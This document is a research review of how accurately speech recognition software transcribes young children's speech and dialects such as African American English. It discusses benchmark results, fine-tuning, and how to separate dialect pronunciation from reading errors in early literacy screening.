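*Causal Structure Discovery for Error Diagnostics of Children's ASR* (2025), by the same researchers, used two algorithms to infer the causal arrows from the data instead of drawing them by hand. Both linked age directly only to substitutions, and background noise only to insertions, which makes sense if the software picks up words from other people in the room. Neither linked gender to errors. In this analysis, fine-tuning weakened the effect of age on Whisper's substitutions from −4.0 to −2.3, but left the effect of length unchanged at −4.8.

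*End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) reports markedly more errors for children than for adults in the same conversations, so the topic and the room cannot fully explain the difference. In one of its two collections, which consists of autism assessments, children with more severe symptoms had higher error rates, both among those up to age 8 and among older children. Children of different ages with similar severity had similar error rates. Age is therefore only a rough guide to how accurately software will recognize a particular child's speech.

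### Error rates in 2026

DrivenData held its On Top of Pasketti competition from January to April 2026. It then retrained the winning approaches on more recordings and released two open models, pasketti-word, which recognises words, and pasketti-phonetic, which recognises individual speech sounds. The table shows both models' results on recordings that DrivenData kept out of the training data, alongside results for PhoneticXeus, a leading open recogniser of speech sounds. Phone error rate works like WER but counts sounds instead of words.

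| Age | WER, pasketti-word | Phone error rate, pasketti-phonetic | Phone error rate, PhoneticXeus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 36% | 66% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 32% | 52% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 16% | 42% |
| Unknown | 18% | 29% | 49% |

DrivenData also ran Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper fine-tuned on a small amount of children's speech. Both made more errors than pasketti-word in every age group. According to DrivenData, the new models make roughly half as many errors as the leading open alternatives.

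The 5% figure for the oldest group may not apply to teenagers reading a passage, because that group's recordings contain individual speech sounds. Whisper does badly on these recordings, but a model trained on similar ones may do well because there are few possible answers. The recordings without an age have a higher WER than any group from age 5 upwards, which suggests that the age groups leave out some difficult speech.

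The group from 5 to 7 also includes both kindergartners and children two years ahead of them. In Singh and colleagues' first study, a small version of Whisper had a WER of 85% in kindergarten, 38% in first grade and 28% in second grade. More than half of the kindergarten errors were inserted words. The researchers also picked the best of four models' transcripts for each recording, which requires knowing what the child said. Even then, WER was 42% in kindergarten, 27% in first grade and 21% in second grade. The 2026 models are much better, but an average of 11% could still hide a large drop in WER between ages five and seven.

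Between ages 3–4 and 5–7, word errors drop by almost two-thirds but phone errors only from 36% to 32%. The comparison is rough, because fewer recordings have phonetic transcripts. Context probably explains much of the difference. All the winners in the word competition used Qwen3-ASR, which joins a speech encoder to a language model. Flasterstein and colleagues concluded that language context seemed to matter as much as recognising the sounds. In the phonetic competition, such models had no clear advantage. If a child says "the monkey ate a nana", the other words help the software to write "banana". When a child gives the sound of a single letter, there are no other words to help, so the phone error rate is more relevant to that task.

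*ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 17 collections of children's sounds, from birth to school age, but measured WER on only two and did not break it down by age. The best model, a fine-tuned Whisper-Large, had a WER of 14.8% on the MyST tutoring sessions and 40.2% on autism assessments. One audio-language model sometimes summarised the speech instead of transcribing it. When a pupil explained at some length why an electromagnet needs electricity, its output was "The electromagnet is not working."

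There is less public evidence on commercial systems. The ChildVox team tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash without any special training, but on classification tasks, not transcription. Its F1 for judging whether a speaker had pronounced /r/ correctly, averaged over the two possible answers, was .70, compared with .84 for the best specialised model. The test had at most 50 recordings of each kind. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with ten hours of children's speech in each of English and Chinese, reports that current systems perform worse on children.

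The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* gives error rates on children's speech for named products, including Amazon Transcribe and Microsoft's Azure. The rates are 15% to 21% for young children and up to 35% for kindergartners. But the studies in its table date from 2020 and 2022, and their titles describe experimental ways of adapting speech recognition to children, not tests of those products. The figures are therefore better read as past research results than as the products' current error rates. One of the studies, from 2020, reported a word error rate of about 34% at ages 4 to 6, 18% at ages 6 to 10 and 11% at ages 11 to 12.

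### A reading system in Bambara

Most languages have far less recorded speech than English. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading in Bambara* (Dembele, Diarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a reading app for Bambara, a language of Mali. The team recorded 60 readers aged 9 to 18 and fine-tuned a model already trained on about 130 hours of Bambara speech. Their test was demanding because neither the 11 children nor the 11 books they read appeared in the training data.

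Fine-tuning reduced the word error rate from 42% to 22% overall and from 56% to 29% for readers under 10. Both rates fell by about half, so the rate for younger readers remained about 1.3 times the overall rate. The under-10 figures are based on only 93 utterances, compared with 527 from readers aged 10 to 15. Since the main collection started at age 9, "under 10" probably means nine-year-olds, perhaps only one or two of them. Five-year-olds learning to read Bambara could well have a higher error rate. The team also tested the app in ten classroom trials and in nine of them judged it suitable for continued use, but every reader in the trials was at least 10.

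### How far fine-tuning helps

Fine-tuning can remove a large share of the errors when the test recordings resemble the training recordings. In their work on the KIRA screener, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Nvidia's Parakeet and cut its WER on MyST by more than a third. They also fine-tuned a version about half the size, and its WER was within 0.11 percentage points of the larger version's. They concluded that the shortage of data now limits accuracy more than model size does.

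Published gains from fine-tuning on children's speech vary widely. The Learning Agency's *finetuning asr models for child voices* cites one study in which WER fell by 20% and another in which it fell by an average of 70%. The gain depends largely on how good the model already is. *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 283 hours of children's speech and tested them on four other collections. WER fell by an average of 19.5% for Whisper but only 3.6% for Parakeet and 5.6% for Nvidia's Canary. Whisper's WER dropped from 69.3% to 24.2% on one collection but rose from 16.3% to 18.3% on another.

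An automatic process selected the training data for that experiment, keeping only recordings on which several recognisers agreed. This saves a great deal of human transcription, but it favours children whose speech software already recognises well. A model trained this way therefore gets less of the speech that schools would most need it to recognise.

Two sets of results compare how the same models perform on different kinds of recordings. Lathouwers and colleagues fine-tuned models on quiet recordings of Dutch children, then tested them on other quiet recordings and on noisy recordings of third-graders reading mostly single words. Kotaro Watanabe, who won the word competition, tested one model before and after fine-tuning, on both the competition's general test set and its classroom recordings. Flasterstein and colleagues published Watanabe's figures.

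| Model | Easier test, WER before and after | Harder test, WER before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Large, Dutch | 16.9% → 5.5% | 77.6% → 78.4% |
| Parakeet, Dutch | 17.9% → 6.2% | 99.9% → 72.6% |
| Parakeet, English competition | 32.0% → 23.5% | 56.8% → 56.1% |

In two of the three rows, fine-tuning brought a large gain on the easier test and almost none on the harder one. The harder Dutch test changed the room, the microphone, the age range and the task at once, so it is impossible to tell from that test which change cancelled the benefit. A useful trial for a school would change one factor at a time, for instance by having the same children read the same page into a headset and into a tablet on the desk.

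Watanabe did better in classrooms by building on a different model, Qwen3-ASR. This winning system had a WER of about 19% on the general test and 48% on the classroom recordings. Flasterstein and colleagues report that the best classroom result was a 44% improvement on KidWhisper. Even with that improvement, the transcript still has nearly one error for every two words.

Developers' own tests can also understate errors. ZFTurbo's *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* reports a WER of 10% for a competition model on data set aside during development, and 20% on the organisers' private test set. The model's description does not explain the difference, but the gap shows why a vendor's internal result cannot replace a trial in a new district.

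Singh and colleagues' first study has the most direct evidence on whether fine-tuning on conversation improves recognition of scripted speech, but its results are inconsistent. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on MyST conversations and tested them on the scripted recordings. In the overall results, wav2vec 2.0's WER fell from 54% to 32%. In the results by grade, it rose in every grade, and Whisper's rose in every grade except kindergarten. The two sets of figures cannot both be right, so it is unclear from this study whether the gains carried over.

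Training on more voices does not always help much, either. Dembele and colleagues' best type of model reached a WER of 23% after fine-tuning on 1.6 hours of readings with no repeated text. Adding 45.6 hours of other readings of the same texts lowered it only to 22%. A smaller model's WER fell much further, from 93% to 40%, but was still far higher. The researchers concluded that the better model would benefit more from new words and sentences than from more recordings of familiar ones.

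### Why error rates from different tests do not form a ranking

The name of a collection does not define a test. Four teams give these figures for Whisper on MyST:

- Dong and colleagues: 38.1% for Whisper large-v3 without fine-tuning
- Singh and colleagues: 21.6% for a small version without fine-tuning
- *CHILDES-Aligned*: 12.8% without fine-tuning
- Feng and colleagues: 14.8% for Whisper-Large after fine-tuning

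The teams probably did not run the same test, since the list would otherwise mean that a small Whisper model is far better than a large one and that fine-tuning can make Whisper worse. Singh and colleagues, for example, removed recordings longer than 30 seconds. Teams may also treat hesitations, spellings and unclear words differently when they compare transcripts. When answers are short, even small differences in method can change the WER a lot. One child in the DrivenData competition said "firetruck", which the software transcribed as "why do not you wear", giving that single-word recording a WER of 500%.

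Private datasets make results even harder to compare across studies. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025), a review of speech tools for children under three, notes that researchers have mostly tested these tools on their own in-house data. The safest comparisons are between models tested in the same study, on the same recordings and with the same scoring rules.

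### From conversation to a reading score

Even a well-measured WER on conversation does not give the error rate of a reading score, partly because of how people transcribe the speech. In DrivenData's word competition, annotators wrote down what the child meant to say and ignored errors and hesitations, so "uh... eye doh-noh" became "I don't know". Such transcripts suit an application that answers a child's questions, but a model trained on them may leave out a reader's stumbles, as Whisper does.

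The other reason is that WER does not show which words the errors affect. Suppose a child reads a 50-word passage and misreads 5 words, so the score should be 45 words correct. Three recognisers each make 5 errors, a WER of 10%, and a program scores the child by comparing each transcript with the passage. The first recogniser mishears 5 correctly read words, and the child scores 40. The second replaces all 5 misread words with the printed ones, and the child scores 50. The third inserts 5 extra words that the scoring program ignores, and the child scores 45.

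Flasterstein and colleagues expect their competition's models to be especially useful in literacy tests, because the software can compare the speech with a known text. They also advise testing the models with the same children and in the same setting where a school would use them. The Learning Agency says that reading aloud usually produces a lower WER than free conversation. That may hold for fluent readers, but the Dutch third-graders in the noisy recordings were also reading aloud, and their speech contained many broken and spelled-out words.

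## How often speech recognition mishears dialect speakers

Speech recognition also makes more errors with speakers of some dialects. Most of the evidence comes from adults, and the best-known study is now a historical baseline. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. They matched 2,141 short recordings from each group on speaker age, gender and recording length.

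The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system had a large gap between the two groups. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript useless, the systems produced useless transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

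### Where the gap arises

A recogniser could do worse with Black speakers because its vocabulary lacks words they use, its language model assigns their sentences low probability, or its acoustic model fits their pronunciation poorly. Koenecke and colleagues checked each possibility. Vocabulary made no difference, because Google's system included at least 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used.

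The companies' language models were not available, so the researchers calculated perplexity with three public ones, including GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of plausible options for each next word. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for Black speakers and 55 for white speakers, so the Black speakers' words were, on average, easier to predict. The researchers think this is partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words.

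The last test compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain any gap. The gap was still as large as before. Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* reports that the systems were again about twice as likely to misunderstand Black speakers. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem lay in the acoustic models.

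Although the phrases were identical, the recordings came from different projects. The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), and the white speakers' from a separate project in California. Johnson, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory study on dialect density estimation*, later found that software could easily distinguish some CORAAL sites by recording quality alone. Differences in microphones and rooms may therefore account for part of the gap in error rates.

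The test also does not rule out errors caused by dialect grammar. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", which one of the speakers said, and 67 for "he's a pastor". Such phrases have little effect on an average over whole recordings, but they can cause errors where they occur.

### Newer systems

Error rates on African American English (AAE) have fallen since 2020. In *Towards Inclusive Low-Resource Speech Technologies*, a dissertation on speech software for AAE-speaking children, Johnson (2024) cites a word error rate (WER) of 16.2% for Whisper-Large on CORAAL. That is less than half the 2020 average for Black speakers, although the two figures come from different selections of recordings.

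Error rates can fall for every group while the gap between groups remains. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. Most of the speakers with minority accents had learned English as a second language. In each set, they compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points.

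The gap narrowed significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, which compares Irish with southern British English, it widened again with the most recent releases, back to its long-term average of about 9 points. Newer models were sometimes far worse than older ones. Meta's MMS, a model designed to cover more than 1,000 languages, had a WER 65 points higher than that of an earlier Whisper model on one set of English sentences from speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language.

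These systems come from different organisations with different aims, so the results do not show that any one company has stopped improving. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 tests in the developers' own technical reports, and only 12 took accent diversity into account, which may explain why a gap can go unnoticed. The comparison includes neither AAE nor children.

### Which features cause errors

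Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, measured how recognition errors vary with two dialect features, dropped final consonants ("col'" for "cold") and reduced -ing endings ("walkin'" for "walking"). They used interviews that 68 speakers gave in Washington, DC, in 1968 and 1969. Alignment software classified each word as full or reduced, and wav2vec 2.0 transcribed the speech. After they adjusted for differences between speakers and between words, the word error rate (WER) was 2.6 percentage points higher with a dropped consonant and 4.0 points higher with a reduced -ing.

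A shortened word can be mistaken for more words. "Tes'" (for "test") differs by one sound from 21 English words, including "guess" and "ten". When the researchers added a language model, the number of wrongly transcribed target words fell from 12,734 to 8,283, and confusions with words that differ by one sound fell from 1,006 to 277. Even with the language model, each dialect feature added about 3 points to the word error rate (WER). The model's training text included transcripts of the same interviews, so a system in ordinary use would probably benefit less from adding a language model.

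The same researchers then studied a feature of grammar as well, in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026). They compared dropped final consonants with the null copula, which is the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences like "she happy". They used 10,036 utterances from 223 CORAAL speakers and five open systems.

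A missing "is" or "are" raised an utterance's word error rate by 9.7 to 13.6 points, depending on the system. A dropped consonant raised it by 3.2 points at most, and in four of the five systems the effect disappeared once the researchers counted each utterance only once. But the systems were less likely to transcribe the word itself correctly when the consonant was dropped. The odds of an exact transcription were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high for the full form as for the reduced one. At 2.2 times the odds, a system that transcribed 60% of the reduced forms correctly would transcribe about 76% of the full forms correctly.

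When both features occurred in one utterance, their effects added together. The estimates are imprecise, though, and the combined effect could be up to about four points larger than the sum or eight points smaller. Larger models did not reduce the penalties. The large version of wav2vec 2.0 had an overall WER of 42%, compared with 48% for the base version, but the null copula raised its WER slightly more.

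Both estimates have weaknesses. Utterances without "is" or "are" probably contain other AAE features too, and they are a word shorter, so each error raises WER a little more. Dropped consonants are hard to identify. Two human annotators agreed on them with a kappa of only .18, and the alignment software agreed with the annotators at .29 and .06. If many words are in the wrong category, the measured effect will be too small. Wav2vec 2.0 also often wrote "tes" for "test", which matches the sound but counts as an error because CORAAL uses standard spelling.

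When a child reads aloud, dropped final consonants may matter more than omitted "is" and "are", even though they have the smaller effect on WER. A reader is less likely than a speaker to leave out "is" and "are" because the words are on the page. A final consonant can be dropped as easily in reading as in conversation, and dropping it affects the individual word, which is the unit counted in a reading score.

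Vowels may matter as well. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems on 16 adults from Washington State. All the recordings came from one project and used the same word list, which avoids some of the doubts about the 2020 audit.

| Speakers | Average WER | Amazon | Apple | Google | IBM |
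|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15% | 7% | 14% | 16% | 21% |
| African American | 20% | 9% | 24% | 26% | 21% |
| Yakama (a Native American people) | 21% | 12% | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Mexican American | 23% | 13% | 24% | 21% | 35% |

Scott and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to vowels, for example in speakers who pronounce "cot" and "caught" differently or "pin" and "pen" alike. Their counts are too small to support this. Apple's system made 1,854 errors with the African American speakers, and only 13 coincided with one of the three features the researchers give figures for. Each group also had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change an average considerably. Mojarad and Tang's 2025 paper cites an earlier study from the same region, by Wassink and colleagues, in which dialect pronunciation accounted for up to 20% of errors, leaving most of them unexplained.

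### Children who speak African American English

Johnson tested several open models on children in grades 3 to 8 from the Atlanta area, who retold a story they had heard. Whisper-Large had a word error rate of 26.8%, wav2vec 2.0 had 37.0%, and HuBERT, another model first trained on audio without transcripts, had 46.7%. Mojarad and Tang's 2025 paper cites earlier work by Johnson and others in which wav2vec 2.0 had error rates, for speakers of African American English alone, of 39% on retelling a story and 30% on describing a picture.

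The table shows Whisper's WER for different groups of the 184 children. The reading and language groups leave out children with other conditions, such as ADHD.

| Group | Children | WER |
|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers | 116 | 26.8% |
| Speakers of other dialects | 68 | 25.4% |
| No reading or language disorder | 32 | 21.1% |
| Reading disorder only | 60 | 26.8% |
| Reading disorder and language impairment | 27 | 34.5% |

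The difference between the dialect groups is only 1.4 points, compared with the 16 points that Koenecke and colleagues found. But the comparison group spoke a mix of general American and Southern English, and Johnson notes that the error rate was high for both groups. The small difference therefore does not show that Whisper recognises AAE-speaking children as well as it recognises children who speak the variety most common in its training data.

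Language impairment made a much larger difference than dialect. Children with both kinds of disorder had a word error rate 13.4 points higher than children with neither. This is a problem even where dialect makes little difference, because a screening test is meant to find these children.

Johnson also used the transcripts to grade the retellings automatically, and these grades were much more accurate than the transcripts. A program based on the language model BERT put 96% of the children in the correct one of five score bands, and it did equally well with Whisper's transcripts and human ones. Transcription errors had little effect because the official score depends on certain key words from the story, and Whisper captured about 94% of them. The bands are also broad. For example, if a story has 50 key words and each band covers ten points, a child who used 35 of them and loses two to recognition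 errors stays in the same band. By contrast, every wrongly rejected word lowers a child's words correct per minute (WCPM) score.

The grading was less accurate for AAE speakers, at 94.1% compared with 99.2% for the other children. With human transcripts the figures were almost identical, 94.0% and 99.2%, so the gap came from the grading program, not speech recognition. Each test set had only about 74 children, and the program misplaced roughly three AAE speakers in each. These numbers are too small to show how large the gap would be in a school district.

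### Dialect density

An annotator measures a child's dialect density by transcribing a recording and counting the AAE features of pronunciation and grammar per word. Johnson and colleagues measured it in 203 children aged 9 to 13 from the same Georgia collection. The average was 0.040, or four features per hundred words, and only 24 children were above 0.1, the level that researchers often regard as high. Many of the 116 children in Johnson's AAE group therefore probably used few AAE features, which may be another reason the gap in WER was so small.

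A child can use more African American English (AAE) in pronunciation than in grammar, or the reverse, so Johnson and colleagues scored the two separately. The grammar score was the share of sentences with at least one AAE feature. Of the 203 children, 95 used no AAE pronunciations in the recordings and 84 used no AAE grammar. A school deciding whether software can score a child's reading would learn more from the pronunciation score.

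Koenecke and colleagues' results by location show that grouping speakers by race can hide differences within a group. They measured dialect density in 50 recordings from each of the three places where they had Black speakers.

| Location | Speakers | Average dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.088 | 31% |
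| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | not measured | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | not measured | 15% |

The systems did almost as well with Black speakers in Rochester as with white speakers in Sacramento, but the word error rate (WER) in Princeville was about twice as high. Recordings with higher dialect density also tended to have higher WER. Black men had a higher average density than Black women (0.13 against 0.096) and a higher WER (41% against 30%). Because there were so few speakers in each place and recording conditions differed, density may not explain the whole pattern.

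Marking features by hand takes expertise that few schools have. Johnson and colleagues trained a program to estimate density from two to three minutes of a child's speech. It uses the frequency of different speech sounds, the pitch and quality of the voice, and grammatical patterns in an automatic transcript. The researchers chose HuBERT to produce the transcripts, even though Whisper makes fewer errors, because Whisper tends to standardise what people say. They give the example of "We wasn't doin' nothin'", which Whisper may turn into "We weren't doing nothing".

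The program assigned 73.8% of the children to the correct density level out of five. Always guessing the most common level would have been right for 39.4%. This result is useful for describing a group, but it is weaker evidence about individual children with high density. So few children had high density that the program could have misclassified most of them with little effect on its overall accuracy. The program may also be less accurate in a new region. Among adults, accuracy was 60% when the training data included speakers from the same cities, but averaged 46% for cities not in the training data.

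Another weakness of density as a predictor of recognition errors is that it weights every feature equally. Two speakers may each use six features per hundred words, one mainly dropping final consonants and the other mainly leaving out "is" and "are". Mojarad and Tang's 2026 results suggest that the second speaker would have a much higher WER in conversation, although the first might lose more points when reading aloud.

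### Spanish-influenced, regional and non-native English

The Mexican American speakers in Scott and colleagues' study had the highest average WER of the four groups, but all were adults. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes another evaluation, of standard American English, AAE, Chicano English and Spanglish (a mixture of Spanish and English). Systems performed worst for women who spoke the minority dialects. In their audit, Koenecke and colleagues found the highest error rate for Black men, so a school should not assume that the same gender will be at a disadvantage in every dialect.

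The evidence on second-language accents has the same limitation. In one of Metzger and colleagues' sets of recordings, the model that did best with Vietnamese-accented English still had a word error rate 10 percentage points higher for that accent than for mainstream American English. None of these comparisons includes a figure for children who are learning English at school.

Johnson reports results on regional speech from two collections of children's recordings, one from California and one from the Atlanta area, where the children spoke Southern English or African American English (AAE). All the children named the same set of single words from a standard pronunciation test. A recogniser trained on about three and a half hours of the California recordings had a word error rate (WER) of 18% for other California children and 70% for the Georgia children. One trained on the Georgia recordings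 had a WER of 24% in Georgia and 57% in California. Dialect may not account for all of this difference, since the two collections may also differ in the children's ages, the rooms and the microphones.

### Age and dialect together

The studies described here do not show how often software mishears five-year-olds with high dialect density. The AAE-speaking children in Johnson's audit were in third grade or above, and the speech recognition studies of kindergartners in the previous section do not separate children by dialect. No study compares younger and older children, including both dialect speakers and non-dialect speakers, on the same task and under the same recording conditions.

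The word error rate (WER) for young dialect speakers depends on how the effects of age and dialect combine. Suppose WER is 10% for older children who speak mainstream English, 18% for older children who speak a dialect, and 30% for young children who speak mainstream English. If the effects add, young dialect speakers will have a WER of 38%. If dialect multiplies errors by the same factor at every age, their WER will be 54%. It could also be lower than 38%, because age and dialect can affect the same words. If the software already mishears a five-year-old's "test", it makes no additional error when the child says "tes'".

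Dialect and young age may compound each other's effects on recognition errors in early screening. Context helps a recogniser to recover a shortened word, as the language model did in Mojarad and Tang's 2025 study, but a kindergartner who reads single words gives it no context. Dropped consonants and missing verbs have additive effects, but that finding concerns two dialect features, so it does not show how dialect and age combine. In the Washington interviews, speakers under 19, the youngest of whom may have been about 10, had a higher WER than speakers in their twenties. But there was no comparison group of mainstream English speakers, so this does not show whether age matters more for AAE speakers than for others.

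### What training on dialect speech achieves

A recogniser's accuracy depends heavily on which children's recordings it is trained on. Johnson trained the same kind of recogniser on the California recordings, the Georgia recordings or both. For some versions, Johnson added augmented data, which are artificially altered copies of the recordings. Johnson's own augmentation method, LPCAugment, separates the sound of the vocal cords from the resonances of the vocal tract, shifts each resonance by a random amount and puts the sound back together. The result sounds like the same word with a different vowel. The augmented versions in the table combine LPCAugment with SpecAugment, a common method that blanks out random parts of the sound.

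| Training recordings | WER, California children | WER, Georgia children |
|---|---|---|
| California | 18.3% | 70.0% |
| California, augmented | 18.6% | 59.8% |
| Georgia | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| California and Georgia | 26.1% | 21.2% |
| California and Georgia, augmented | 18.9% | 13.3% |

Augmentation alone lowered the Georgia children's WER by 10 points, while adding a few hours of real Georgia recordings lowered it by 49. Augmentation was therefore a poor substitute for local recordings, though it helped when combined with them. These gains would probably be smaller for passages, because the children in the training and test recordings said the same words.

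Without augmentation, training on both groups raised the California children's WER from 18% to 26%. A developer who adds dialect recordings therefore needs to check the results for every group, not just the one the recordings are meant to help. The gains also depend on the type of recogniser. With an older design that has a separate language model, adding the Georgia recordings cut the Georgia children's WER only from 76% to 38%, and augmentation reduced it to about 35%.

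Fine-tuning on children's speech in general helped less. When Johnson fine-tuned HuBERT on My Science Tutor, a collection of children's tutoring sessions, the model's word error rate on the Georgia retellings fell from 46.7% to 42.5%. Whisper, without any such fine-tuning, was still far more accurate.

Training a recogniser on equal amounts of data from each dialect does not guarantee equal performance. Mojarad and Tang's 2026 paper cites a study of Irish by Lonergan and colleagues, in which a recogniser trained on a balanced mix of dialects still performed unequally across them. Recognisers that rely on language models are also limited by a shortage of dialect text. According to research that Mojarad and Tang cite, African American English makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text, and common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English.

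## Telling a dialect or immature pronunciation from a reading error

Software that heard every sound correctly would still have to decide which sounds count as reading errors. A child who says "wain" for "rain" has usually recognised the word but cannot yet pronounce /r/. A listener can guess this because few children know the word "wain". "Ring" is harder to score, because the same child will say "wing", and so may a classmate who can pronounce /r/ but guesses the word from its last three letters.

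Dialect creates the same problem. Brown, Sibley and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of dialect use on a basic component of learning to read*, point out that "cold" without its last consonant sounds like "coal". One child may read "cold" correctly and say it the way everyone at home does, while another overlooks the last letter and reads "coal". If the two recordings sound the same, neither a human nor a machine can tell from that word alone which child misread it.

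How a child reads the rest of the sentence sometimes helps distinguish a dialect pronunciation from a reading error. Labov and Baker (2010), in *What is a reading error?*, describe an eight-year-old African American boy who read "told" as "tol'" in the sentence "I told you all about Ray and his bad cat". "Tol'" looks like ordinary African American English (AAE), but he then failed to read "Ray" and read "his" as "has", so he may not have understood "told" either. Another eight-year-old read "I played it cool" as "I play it cool" but made no mistake in the next nine words, which included the past tense "took". That child probably did understand "played", though neither case is certain.

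### What the rules ask of examiners

Human-scored tests handle this by instructing examiners. The University of Oregon's *Administration and Scoring Guide* (2026) for the DIBELS tests says not to penalise children for accent, dialect or articulation, and acknowledges that this is a difficult part of scoring. The problem mainly affects two tasks, splitting a spoken word into its sounds and reading made-up words, but it can also affect word lists and passages. For example, Spanish speakers often hear two vowels in "ray" where English speakers hear one, so a child who splits the word into three sounds instead of two still gets full credit.

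In its summary of the rule, *Guidelines for Speech Language Pathologists and DIBELS*, Utah's Jordan School District says, for example, that an examiner should give credit if a child who always says /th/ for /s/ splits "rest" into /r/ /e/ /th/ /t/. The district calls this a professional judgement, based on the child's responses and what the examiner already knows about the child's speech. A class teacher has that knowledge by spring, but it isn't available to a visiting examiner in September or to software with no previous record of the child's speech.

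Made-up words are the hardest case. First graders taking DIBELS may have to read "brold", and the AAE rule that turns "cold" into "col'" also turns "brold" into "brol'". But the task tests whether a child can turn letters into sounds, and a made-up word has no meaning that could show whether a child who says "brol'" decoded the "d".

Examiners seem to find the scoring rules hard to apply. In its notice about the new edition, *The DIBELS 8th Edition Administration and Scoring Guide has been updated*, the university says the scoring has not changed, but the guide now clarifies commonly misunderstood points and has more examples. Mojarad and Tang's two annotators worked from recordings and still agreed on dropped consonants only slightly more often than expected by chance, whereas an examiner hears the word once, with a timer running.

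### A statistical test

Labov and Baker looked for a way to tell how often a given pronunciation is a misreading. They tested 627 children in Philadelphia, Atlanta and California, all in grades 2 to 4 and all of whom had scored in the bottom third in reading. Each child read a story aloud while a researcher wrote down every departure from the standard pronunciation of the text. A program then classified a departure as a potential error if it matched a form that occurs in everyday speech, such as "tol'" for "told", and as a clear error if it did not, such as "boat" for "blood".

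The program next counted the mistakes in the rest of the clause. A child who misreads a word loses some of the context that would help with the next words, so more mistakes should follow. Labov and Baker call this the word's "semantic shadow". If "tol'" is only a pronunciation, the child should make no extra mistakes after it.

Weak readers make more mistakes everywhere, which could produce the same pattern. But when Labov and Baker compared mistakes within each child, all but 17 of the 627 children made more after clear errors than after correct readings. They also used "sneaked" as a control word. Many children read it as "snuck", which they could do only if they had understood it. The rate of mistakes after "snuck" was 0.08, close to the 0.07 after other correct readings and well below the 0.12 after clear errors.

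The table shows results for some of the potential errors in each group. "Between" means the rate of later mistakes differed significantly from the rates after both correct readings and clear errors.

| Printed word and reading | African American | White | Latino, learned to read in Spanish first | Latino, learned to read in English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "last" as "las'" | Between | Correct | Between | Correct |
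| "passed" as "pass" | Correct | Correct | Between | Between |
| "started" as "start" | Correct | Too few | Between | Correct |
| "Ray's" as "Ray" | Between | Misread | Misread | Between |
| "knows" as "know" | Between | Misread | Misread | Misread |
| "cats" as "cat" | Correct | Too few | Misread | Misread |
| "gave" as "give" | Correct | Between | Misread | Misread |

The same pronunciation can therefore mean different things in different groups. African American children who read "cats" as "cat" read as well afterwards as when they had read the word correctly. Latino children made more mistakes after dropping the ending, probably because they did not fully know what it meant. A scorer that always accepts "cat" will miss real difficulties among Latino children, and one that always rejects it will penalise African American children for their dialect.

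The first row is surprising, because dropping the last consonant of "last" is one of the best-known features of AAE. If such readings were always just pronunciation, African American children should have made later mistakes about as often after them as after correct readings. The "between" result suggests that some were pronunciations and others were misreadings. For example, if the rate of later mistakes were 0.07 after correct readings, 0.12 after misreadings and 0.09 after "las'", about two in five of the "las'" readings would have been misreadings. Labov and Baker nevertheless conclude that dropped final consonants have little to do with reading, which fits their results for "passed" better than those for "last".

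On average, each child made between five and six potential errors and 30 clear ones, so about one departure in six or seven was ambiguous. As Labov and Baker stress, the method cannot determine whether any individual potential error was a reading error, because it works only on averages over many children. It also needs a clause to follow the word, so it cannot be used on the single words and sounds in kindergarten screening.

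### Experiments on listeners

An examiner who cannot tell from the sound whether a child misread a word may rely on assumptions about the speaker. Evans, Munson and Edwards (2018), in *Does Speaker Race Affect the Assessment of Children's Speech Accuracy?*, asked speech-language pathologists and people without clinical training to rate how accurately children had said words that are pronounced differently in AAE. The listeners heard the words with no picture, with African American children's faces or with European American children's faces.

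Both the pathologists and the other listeners rated the words as more accurate when they saw African American faces. The effect was about as large in both groups, and it was generally strongest for words that listeners without a picture had judged to contain an error. No measure of listeners' knowledge of African American English or attitudes to race predicted their ratings.

In this experiment, which writers on automated scoring cite as evidence of human bias, listeners were more lenient towards children they took to be Black. They apparently assumed these children spoke AAE and made allowances, much as the DIBELS rule requires. But a face is poor evidence of dialect. A Black child who speaks standard English and misreads "cold" as "coal" would get the same allowance, while a white child whose dialect drops the final consonant would not.

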